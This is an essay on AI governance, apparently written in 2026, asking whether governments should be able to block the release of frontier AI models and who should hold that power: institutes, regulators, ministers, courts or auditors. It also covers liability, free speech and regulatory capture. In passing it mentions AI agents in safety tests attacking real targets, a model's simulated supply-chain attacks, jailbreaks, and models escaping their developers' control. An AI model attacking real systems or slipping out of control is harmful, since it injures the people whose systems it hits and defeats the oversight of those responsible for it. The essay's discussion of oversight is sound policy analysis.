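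Developers themselves have given reasons to doubt them. In January 2026, Amodei predicted that competition would make it harder to focus on the risks of autonomous AI, and wrote, "I believe the only solution is legislation" (quoted by Glenn Lockwood). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees, but points out that Anthropic is winning this race and preparing to go public. He argues that the industry should not regulate itself.

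In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He also said that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

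The record supports the premise, mainly because of the word "reliably". OpenAI paused its training after failures had already happened, and it decided for itself when to resume. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of foresight, but it is one decision by one company. A few good decisions give limited reassurance because the public needs every leading developer to be careful. If five developers each had a dangerous model ready, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding it back, the chance that all five would do so is only 59 per cent.

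A law could also help developers who would like to wait. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two rivals. In one version, both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will not. If two companies are in that position, a rule that binds both can assure each that the other will pause.

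AI companies could instead agree among themselves to limit their rate of progress. Amodei has proposed this for companies in democratic countries, with an antitrust waiver to make the agreement lawful, so his plan would need the government's help too.

### Delayed benefits and trapped models

When the press reported in 2026 that the White House was considering a review of new models, an analyst at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, called pre-approval "a giant step backwards for innovation". *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the remark and says the analyst was wrong to think Britain already had such a system.

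Amodei favours a power to block, but his father's death illustrates the harm delay can do. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a new model would speed up medical research, holding it back could lead to deaths. A single hold of a few weeks would probably do little harm of this kind, since research that takes years rarely depends on one month's access. A permanent system that slowed every release would do much more harm.

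A more immediate problem is that a hold also keeps the model from people who would use it to repair software. An authority can avoid most of this loss by letting selected defenders use the model early, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Small organisations that nobody thinks to include would still have to wait.

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raises a different objection in comments published by Encode. She argues that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would do nothing about these risks, she says, and would lengthen the time a company had a powerful model that outside experts could not examine. The Hugging Face breach supports her argument. A power to block public release would therefore need to come with outside access to internal models, and preferably with power over internal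 use, or it could leave the public less informed and not much safer.

### Rivals abroad

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI — but they're classified* (2026) argues that even a 30-day review gives China time to steal American technology and perhaps overtake the United States. On this view, the best defence against Chinese AI is to develop American AI faster.

The objection is much stronger against a pause in development than against a hold on release. A developer can keep training its next model while the government examines the finished one. The leading Chinese models that AISI tested were at least four months behind on cyber tasks, so one 30-day hold would not erase the lead even if all American work stopped for the month. Thieves can try to steal a model's weights whether or not the model is on sale. A hold could also slow some copying, because rivals cannot train on a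 model's answers until they can get them.

Long or repeated holds would be more harmful. They could cost American companies revenue for their next models and lead foreign customers to buy from suppliers with more dependable access. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the current "voluntary" review as restricting access to frontier AI and departing from the administration's earlier policy of intervening less. An American block would also hurt British and Japanese companies, which would have no say in it.

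An international agreement would answer the objection better, but the US and Chinese governments have both been hostile to slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. In the Leuven model, a government that expects the winner to gain everything has less reason to accept any agreement. A country acting alone should therefore keep its holds on deployment short.

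### Protection for large companies

The economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The New Indian Express observes that his theory helps answer Trump's question about why the leaders of an industry would ask for rules that could ruin them. A company with thousands of employees can afford months of testing and a department of lawyers, but a smaller competitor may not be able to, even if its model is safer.

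Anthropic's proposal tries to avoid this by exempting smaller companies. It would cover a developer only if it used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would protect start-ups from the cost of compliance, but it would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic accepts that the law may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

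A power to block could entrench the largest companies, but the risk depends on how broadly the power applies. A rule that applied to every model would protect those companies most, because they could spread its cost over the most customers. An emergency order against one model would do little to keep new companies out.

### Political misuse

A president could use a power over AI models to punish a company he disliked. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a dispute dating back to February 2026, in which the Defense Department has tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Because of that dispute, Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June order was about safety or an attempt to crush the company. The Center for American Progress also imagines an administration giving the Republican Party, but not the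 Democratic Party, early access to a new model, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back its competitor's.

Probably the most serious objection to creating the power is that an official who can delay a model can also quietly ask for changes in what it says about politics. A developer in a hurry might agree, and the public might never find out. The objection is serious because people also use models for communication and research.

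The danger would exist even without a new law, though, because the government has already used export controls to take a model offline. The relevant comparison is between a power with legal limits and the improvised one that officials use now. The Center for American Progress deeply distrusts this administration but accepts that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override a president's decision.

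Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to sue for any remedy, with a faster process for imminent catastrophes, and to hold equally capable models to the same standard. A bill reported in October 2026 took a similar approach. The Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, but no official could suspend one unilaterally, according to Mehr News Agency, which cites Reuters and Politico.

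A judge would be a useful check on an official with a grudge, but judges often defer to the government on national security and may see only the evidence that officials choose to show them. Judicial review would also achieve little if officials could still use export controls whenever they expected to lose in court, so a statute reduces the risk of political misuse only if it replaces that improvised power.

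### Whether blocking a model restrains speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes courts suspicious of "prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking or publishing. If releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing system could be a prior restraint.

Mark and Scher begin with a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein objected to rules requiring a licence to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed with him that software could be speech. Mark and Scher read the later appeal decision as excluding object code, which is written for machines rather than people. They think courts would treat a model's weights similarly, since people don't exchange ideas by discussing trillions of individual parameters. Training algorithms are more likely to be protected, because engineers write, read and discuss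 them.

None of this is settled, because *Bernstein* is not binding precedent and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Mark and Scher also expect the First Amendment to protect what people write with a model's help. Users could therefore argue that an order had taken away a tool they used to express themselves, though that argument would be weaker if they could easily switch to another model.

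The legal test would depend on what the government restricted, and a ban on publishing AI research would face the hardest one. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, it had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a judge did stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

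A licensing system for models would face an easier legal test. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify any refusal. If a court decided that the safety tests had nothing to do with the content of speech, the system might not need even these safeguards. That is harder to argue for a test of whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon. If a court decided that such a test did concern content, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could succeed. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

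Drug-style approval puts the burden of proof on the developer. If releasing a model is protected speech, the Constitution may instead require the government to prove that the model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be legally safer, because the Commerce Secretary would have to produce evidence. A developer could also challenge a provisional order on free-speech grounds immediately.

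Coleman (2026) advised Kentucky legislators against special regulatory regimes for AI and recommended using existing laws, such as those on fraud and defamation. Those laws can deal with much of what people do with a chatbot, but they offer little help against a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself. Mark and Scher expect free speech to be a smaller obstacle to licensing than the slowness of federal agencies, though they want governments to restrict dangerous models and may therefore be optimistic about the courts. The constitutional objection seems strong enough to affect how a blocking power is designed, but probably not to rule one out.

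### Liability, insurance and disclosure

If a cheaper measure would prevent the same harm, a government shouldn't need to block anything.

Liability gives a developer a reason to take precautions without asking officials to predict anything. The New Indian Express reports that Anthropic's stock market listing is expected to value it at more than $2 trillion. A company of that size could survive a $1 billion judgment, but it could not compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic. The victim of a cyberattack may also not be able to find out which model the attacker used, and a developer that never expects to pay has little reason to be careful. So liability is most useful for moderate harms with an identifiable cause. A blocking power shouldn't weaken liability, and Anthropic's framework says that compliance with the new rules should not give developers immunity from lawsuits.

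Compulsory insurance would give an insurer a financial stake in a model's safety before any harm occurred. The insurer could demand better safeguards or refuse cover, which would amount to a private power to block deployment. But insurers normally set prices from past losses, and there are no past AI catastrophes. One flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once. American nuclear power faced similar difficulties. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance but limits their liability, and they still need a government licence.

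Disclosure has the broadest support. Representative Sam Liccardo says that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and similar incidents to the Commerce Department. A supporter quoted in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* praised the bill for doing this "without dictating how companies innovate".

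These duties would be useful under any system, since no authority can act on a danger it hasn't heard about. But they may face constitutional challenges of their own, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) identifies California as an early test case. A developer can also disclose a problem and continue anyway. OpenAI reported Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks in its system card and still made its own decision to release the model, which may have been the right one.

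The government could also use its position as a customer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants it to withhold contracts from companies whose models fail a security review, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. This would avoid a general ban, but a company with enough private customers could ignore the review.

Together, these measures could deal with most ordinary harms at less cost than a licensing system. They would still not be enough where the harm was irreversible and the developer intended to go ahead. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants incident reporting, liability rules and authority to halt catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. That combination makes sense, because with reporting and liability rules in place, the government would seldom need to halt a model.

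### Which power each premise supports

A government could use the same five premises to argue for an emergency order, a short review before release, or compulsory approval of every frontier model, but the premises do not support all three equally well.

| Premise | Emergency suspension | Short review before release | Approval of every frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm to outsiders | Supports it, most clearly for cyberattacks | Supports it for models with dangerous capabilities | Gives little reason to include models without such capabilities |
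| Correction can come too late | Supports it only if someone notices the danger in time | Supports it, especially for open weights | Supports it where the harm would be irreversible |
| An authority can identify dangerous releases | Requires good evidence about one model | Requires tests that find serious faults within the deadline | Requires tests good enough to show that a model is safe |
| Developers will not reliably hold back | Supports it when a developer refuses to stop | Supports it, since even careful developers may fear falling behind | Supports outside checks, but not necessarily a veto over every release |
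| The power prevents more harm than it causes | Likely, with a time limit and prompt access to a court | Plausible, if release can proceed when the authority misses its deadline | Doubtful while tests are weak and officials have wide discretion |

The case for emergency suspension is the strongest. The authority needs evidence about only one model, and a mistaken order against a hosted service is fairly easy to reverse. However, suspension is not enough on its own, because it depends on somebody noticing the danger in time.

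A short review would help with that. The case for review is strongest when a developer plans to publish the weights of an unusually capable model. It is weaker for a routine update to a hosted service, because the developer can withdraw the update if something goes wrong.

Compulsory approval of every frontier model would require much more of the authority, which would have to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones accurately enough to justify delaying all of them, and do so without favouring large companies or the president's friends. Amodei already wants testing like the FAA's for the most powerful models. He thinks stricter measures may become necessary if AI systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft. In that case, a wrongly approved model could do so much damage that even a slow and error-prone approval system might be worth having.

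## Who should hold the power

The power to block AI models should probably belong permanently to a separate regulator that takes technical advice from an AI safety institute and has to defend its orders quickly in court. The institutes have the best testers, but they depend on developers' cooperation and might lose some of it if they could punish developers for what the tests found. Ministers can act within hours, but they sometimes act for the wrong reasons.

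### AI products that other authorities have stopped

Privacy, transport and communications regulators have already taken AI products off the market. The table lists the main cases, along with the two American interventions of June 2026.

| Product and place | Authority | Legal ground | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | EU privacy law | About four weeks | OpenAI changed its privacy notices and age checks |
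| Cruise robotaxis, California, 2023 | Department of Motor Vehicles | Danger to the public, and misleading the department about safety | Permanent in effect | General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024 |
| DeepSeek chatbot, Italy, 2025 | Data protection authority | EU privacy law | No end date | The app left Italian app stores |
| DeepSeek app, South Korea, 2025 | Privacy commission | Korean privacy law; the company followed a recommendation | About ten weeks, for new downloads only | The app returned with a new privacy policy |
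| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Communications authorities | Rules on obscene content, after Grok made sexual images of real people | About three weeks and 12 days | Access returned after X, which runs the service, promised safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5, worldwide, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Export controls | 18 days | Anthropic added a classifier |
| GPT-5.6, worldwide, 2026 | White House offices | None; they made a request | 13 days of limited access | General release on 9 July |

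Italy's data protection authority took only two days to act against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The order did not affect copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

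On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that Cruise employees had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

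The Italian and Korean authorities examined how companies handled personal data, and the California department judged how a car behaved on a street and whether the company was honest about it. None of these regulators had to decide whether a model was too capable. An order to block a model because of its skill at cyberattacks would need evidence that an ordinary regulator couldn't produce or check. But a regulator could get that evidence from an institute, so the institute wouldn't need the power to block models itself.

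GPT-5.6 differs from the other cases in the table because no one in government has acknowledged making a decision. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to offer the model only to government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI said customers would need government clearance (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Two weeks later the Commerce Department reportedly approved a wider release after more testing, though *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* (Politis) noted that the authorities had not confirmed this. A White House official then told Axios that there had been no approval, because OpenAI didn't need one (*Scoop*, 2026). A customer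 denied access would have had no official decision to challenge.

### Would developers confide in a body that can punish them?

The main argument against giving an institute the power to block deployment is that developers share more with a body that cannot punish them. AISI's experience gives this some support. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The institute tells the companies what it finds, and Xander Davies, one of its computer scientists, says they "try to fix it, report something back to us".

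An institute with the power to block deployment could lose engineers' voluntary help even if its legal access improved. A law can make a developer hand over a model or a document, but it can't easily make an engineer mention a worry that nobody has asked about, or suggest where a test is likely to find a fault.

But the threat of punishment can also produce cooperation. Eighteen days after the Commerce Department restricted its models, Anthropic promised to expand the US government's early access to new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and promptly report significant jailbreaks. Some of this was already happening, and Anthropic had a reason to be generous while it was getting its product back. It also kept control over how much its staff would volunteer.

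American aviation has separated investigation from enforcement for half a century. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft or fine an airline. The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines contribute experts to an investigation, but not lawyers or insurers. People who sue over a crash cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence. These rules make it safer for a company to be frank. The separation is incomplete, since the FAA takes part in the investigations and can act on the facts they uncover.

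The NTSB can also subpoena witnesses and documents, so it doesn't depend on goodwill the way AISI does. Its success is therefore weak support for leaving an institute with voluntary access.

Aviation offers a better test of whether people will be candid with a regulator that can punish them. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year and found that pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the scheme to NASA, which removes names before passing reports on. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. Pilots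 and others have since filed about two million reports. Some of them would no doubt have reported to the FAA anyway, but the FAA itself concluded that another body should collect the reports.

Separation can also leave a known danger in place. After a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off New York in July 1996, killing 230 people, the NTSB recommended changes to stop vapour in fuel tanks from igniting. The FAA issued its final rule on the subject in 2008. The Transportation Department must answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal, but it has no deadline for acting on the ones it accepts.

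Nuclear regulation combines inspection with enforcement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every plant, requires operators to report serious events within hours, and can shut a reactor down. Even so, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio persuaded the NRC in 2001 to postpone a safety inspection. When the reactor stopped for refuelling in early 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of its lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The company later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and paid $28 million.

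Cruise also misled its regulators. In 2024 it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation of the San Francisco accident. Boeing played down its MCAS software to the FAA, which could refuse certification. Both companies had something to lose by being honest, which fits the candour argument. But separating the investigator from the enforcer would not necessarily have made them confess, because they would have expected the enforcer to find out eventually. Because California had the power to punish, it could also respond to the deception by taking away Cruise's permits, which a purely advisory institute could not have done.

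Separation therefore seems most useful for near misses and problems nobody understands yet, and least useful when a company already knows it has done something serious. For AI, a legislature could give an institute the right to test models and a separate regulator the power to block them. It would have to specify what information the two share. If the institute reported every fault, developers would treat it as part of the regulator, but if it reported nothing, it might be unable to stop a launch it knew was dangerous. The law could let developers fix ordinary faults in confidence but require the institute to report evidence of severe danger at once. Developers would have the strongest reason to hide that evidence, so the regulator would still need inspectors and penalties for concealment.

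Enforcement would also change the institute's research. AISI can now try a new kind of test and publish a result it labels interim. If it had to defend every test in court, it would probably prefer established methods, and methods in this field go out of date quickly. AISI would also have been in an awkward position if it had to punish OpenAI for the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, because agents in AISI's own tests attacked real targets the same month.

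In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute took the opposing view that AISI itself should have the power to block deployment. Drug regulators can set demanding standards, it argued, because a company that ignores them cannot sell its product. Without similar leverage, it said, testing methods would develop to suit the companies. But a separate regulator could supply that leverage if it had to respond to AISI's findings. *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* (Margetts, McBride and Mökander, 2024) also recommended keeping AISI independent and leaving regulation to each sector's own authorities.

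The European Union has given both functions to the Commission, but the Commission's enforcement powers are too new to tell whether European developers have become more guarded.

### Security agencies and ministers

A security agency such as the NSA knows a lot about cyberattacks and can compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about what attackers are planning. Its staff already have the security clearances that most outside testers lack. This makes it the obvious candidate for judging cyber risk, and the American AI Security Act would have it conduct the review. Its expertise in biology, or in models that escape their developers' control, is less obvious.

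The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. It kept a useful flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years. After someone stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. An agency that can delay a model's release could have the model to itself during the delay, and might be tempted to prolong it.

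Secrecy would make such a motive hard to detect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. Analysts thought a civilian body was more likely than a security agency to share its findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research group, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that treating model safety as a national security matter also pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

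A regulator can use secret evidence without being a security agency. AISI recruits from the intelligence services, and according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI's interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. A regulator could likewise employ cleared staff and take classified advice while making the decision itself.

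A minister or cabinet secretary can act fastest. Voters can also hold a minister's government responsible, which they can't do with a judge or an auditor. The suspension of Fable 5 shows that this accountability may be weak when the minister's reasons are secret. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence among former White House AI czar David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, with little effect on the decision. Jeffrey Kessler's testimony that CAISI assesses such risks could still be accurate if CAISI submitted an assessment and more powerful people ignored it.

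The administration may have had good grounds for the order, but a minister with a grudge could have sent the same letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's claim that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that Amazon and five other companies had found the jailbreak. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable cyber abilities.

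Foreign users have even less protection, since they can't vote the minister out. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts, because users in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning.

A minister is therefore better suited to issuing an order that lasts a few days than to holding a permanent power. Under American surveillance law, the Attorney General can immediately authorise a wiretap against a suspected foreign agent in an emergency, but must apply to a court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let a minister stop a model at once and require a judge to look at the evidence within a week.

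### Courts

A court that rules on applications to block deployment is the most independent holder of the power. Judges must normally give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. Courts can also act quickly. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary, and such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. Judges can examine secret documents in private.

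Judges know little about AI, however, and an urgent hearing gives them little time to learn. If only the government's experts have tested the model, the judge may have no way to tell whether a jailbreak is serious. The court could appoint its own expert, perhaps from an institute in another country, but most institutes have seen only some of the leading models.

A court also cannot look for danger itself, so another body has to test the model, notice the problem and bring the case. Giving a court the final decision therefore leaves open who should be able to bring a case.

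### Private auditors whose refusal counts

A legislature could license private auditors and forbid the release of a model that fails its audit. The audit firms could pay market salaries and grow with the industry, and a president would find it harder to pressure several private firms than one agency.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, from aircraft certification to company accounts. Public bodies were more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive, and checking a company's claims was expensive. For advanced AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, supervised by public bodies, could audit a company's management and security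 and run simpler tests. The study describes who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure how well each arrangement works, so it is better evidence of what governments have found practical than of what is safest.

Most current plans make the audit compulsory without giving the auditor a veto. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Transformer notes that developers would not have had to follow the auditors' recommendations. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, says that more powerful models are becoming harder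 to oversee (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

States have also started to legislate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. Legislators removed an earlier version's requirement for annual audits from 2030. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires outside audits. Requiring developers to undergo an audit is much weaker than requiring them to pass one, but it creates evidence that a regulator or court could use.

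If an auditor's refusal could stop a release, the developer's choice of auditor would matter a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

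The method would be harder to apply to AI. A second inspector can reliably measure the same chimney, but two competent testers may disagree about a model. There are also few developers and few qualified testing firms, so many auditors will have worked for one of the developers or hope to. Random assignment and payment from a central fund would still remove the simplest pressure on auditors, the fear of losing the client.

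If a private firm refused to approve a product, the developer would also need to be able to appeal to a public body. Otherwise a firm with no public mandate could keep a product off the market because it had misunderstood the test or feared being blamed if something went wrong.

### Staff, pay and money

Whoever holds the power will need technical staff, and the American institute, CAISI, has too few. Its new official name appears on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. It gets $10 million a year from Congress and, for two years, another $5 million a year from a government loan. The loan explains why some accounts put AISI's budget at six times CAISI's and others at eight. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

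CAISI has so few people that it would be expected to find less than AISI, and the results may reflect this. According to Transformer, the developers' documents on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. But developers choose what to put in those documents, and CAISI may have reported problems they left out.

Stein and colleagues give a rough first estimate that a public body auditing AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees. The Ada Lovelace Institute says an established safety regulator costs over £100 million a year, and that one for AI might cost more because of the skills and computing it requires. It suggests charging the industry. A compulsory levy set by law would be safer than negotiated fees, because a developer could use the negotiations to press for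 an easier review.

Pay is a harder problem because federal rules cap most American civil service salaries at a little under $200,000, while leading developers offer senior researchers several times as much. AISI has advertised research posts at up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. Both institutes have attracted people who could earn far more elsewhere, partly because the work is interesting and gives them early access to new models. A regulator's routine casework might appeal to them less. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) calls for well-paid, nonpartisan experts, although it proposes that they run a voluntary testing body.

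Better pay would not solve CAISI's leadership problem. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months. By November the head of NIST was also running the centre, and officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press. Reporting to the White House might bring the centre more influence and money, but it would also make it harder to deliver a finding against a company the president liked.

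| Possible holder | Expertise | Access to secrets | Independence | Speed | Reasons and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Strong in Britain, thinner elsewhere | Good, but often depends on developers' consent | Usually inside a ministry, and needs developers' goodwill | Days to weeks | Little experience of formal decisions |
| Separate regulator | Must borrow it from an institute or build its own | Good, if it has compulsory access and cleared staff | Can be strong, but needs protection from both sides | Days in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | Strong |
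| Security agency | Strong on cyberattacks, weaker elsewhere | Best for state secrets | Fairly distant from industry, close to the government | Days | Weak, because much of the evidence is secret |
| Minister | Depends on advisers | Good | Weak towards politicians; lobbyists may have access | Hours | Answers to legislators, but may give no reasons |
| Court | Depends on expert witnesses | Can examine secrets in private | Strongest | Hours for a temporary order, months for a full case | Strongest |
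| Licensed auditors | Can be strong | Good for company secrets, poor for state secrets | Fairly distant from politicians; towards industry, depends on who chooses and pays them | Weeks | Weak without an appeal to a public body |

### Protection against political misuse and capture

The United States has traditionally kept officials from using such a power to punish a company by giving it to a board with members from both parties and fixed terms. Congress can no longer rely on this protection, because President Trump removed three CPSC commissioners and the Supreme Court later held that he could dismiss a member of a similar commission. In May 2025 he also dismissed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, so even members of a body that only investigates can be removed. Other countries can still protect a regulator's members by law, but an American statute would have to rely more on rules about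 the decision itself.

One such rule would be a published severity scale. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting one for jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it requires, and how easily someone could discover it. If the law made officials apply the same scale to every developer, they would have trouble treating one company's minor jailbreak as an emergency while ignoring a similar one at a rival. The companies shouldn't write the final version, though, because they could set the scores so that almost nothing counted as severe.

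A legislature could also require a signed finding from the institute before anyone blocked a model for more than a few days. A minister who wanted to punish a company would then need the testers' agreement, and the testers could not block a model alone. This would do little if the minister could keep replacing the institute's director until one agreed to sign. The finding should therefore name the tests and results behind it, and a judge should be able to question the people who ran the tests.

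A regulator that favours a developer can also ignore a warning about it, and there may then be no order for anyone to challenge. One remedy, modelled on the 90-day rule for NTSB recommendations, would be to require the regulator to answer a serious warning from the institute in writing, perhaps within a week, and later publish its answer without the dangerous technical details. Legislators and journalists could then see whether it treated similar warnings about different companies the same way.

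Industry can capture a regulator without corruption. Regulators learn most of what they know from the companies they supervise, and many of their staff come from those companies or hope to join them. OpenAI has lobbied to strengthen CAISI, perhaps because it respects the centre's testing, or because it would rather deal with testers it knows than with the security agencies.

The choice of department matters too. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, and Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments for that reason. Congress has separated promotion from regulation before. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to the NRC. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, it removed the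 promotion of air travel from the FAA's duties. The FAA still missed the problems with the 737 MAX two decades later, so a regulator can become too close to an industry even after losing the duty to promote it.
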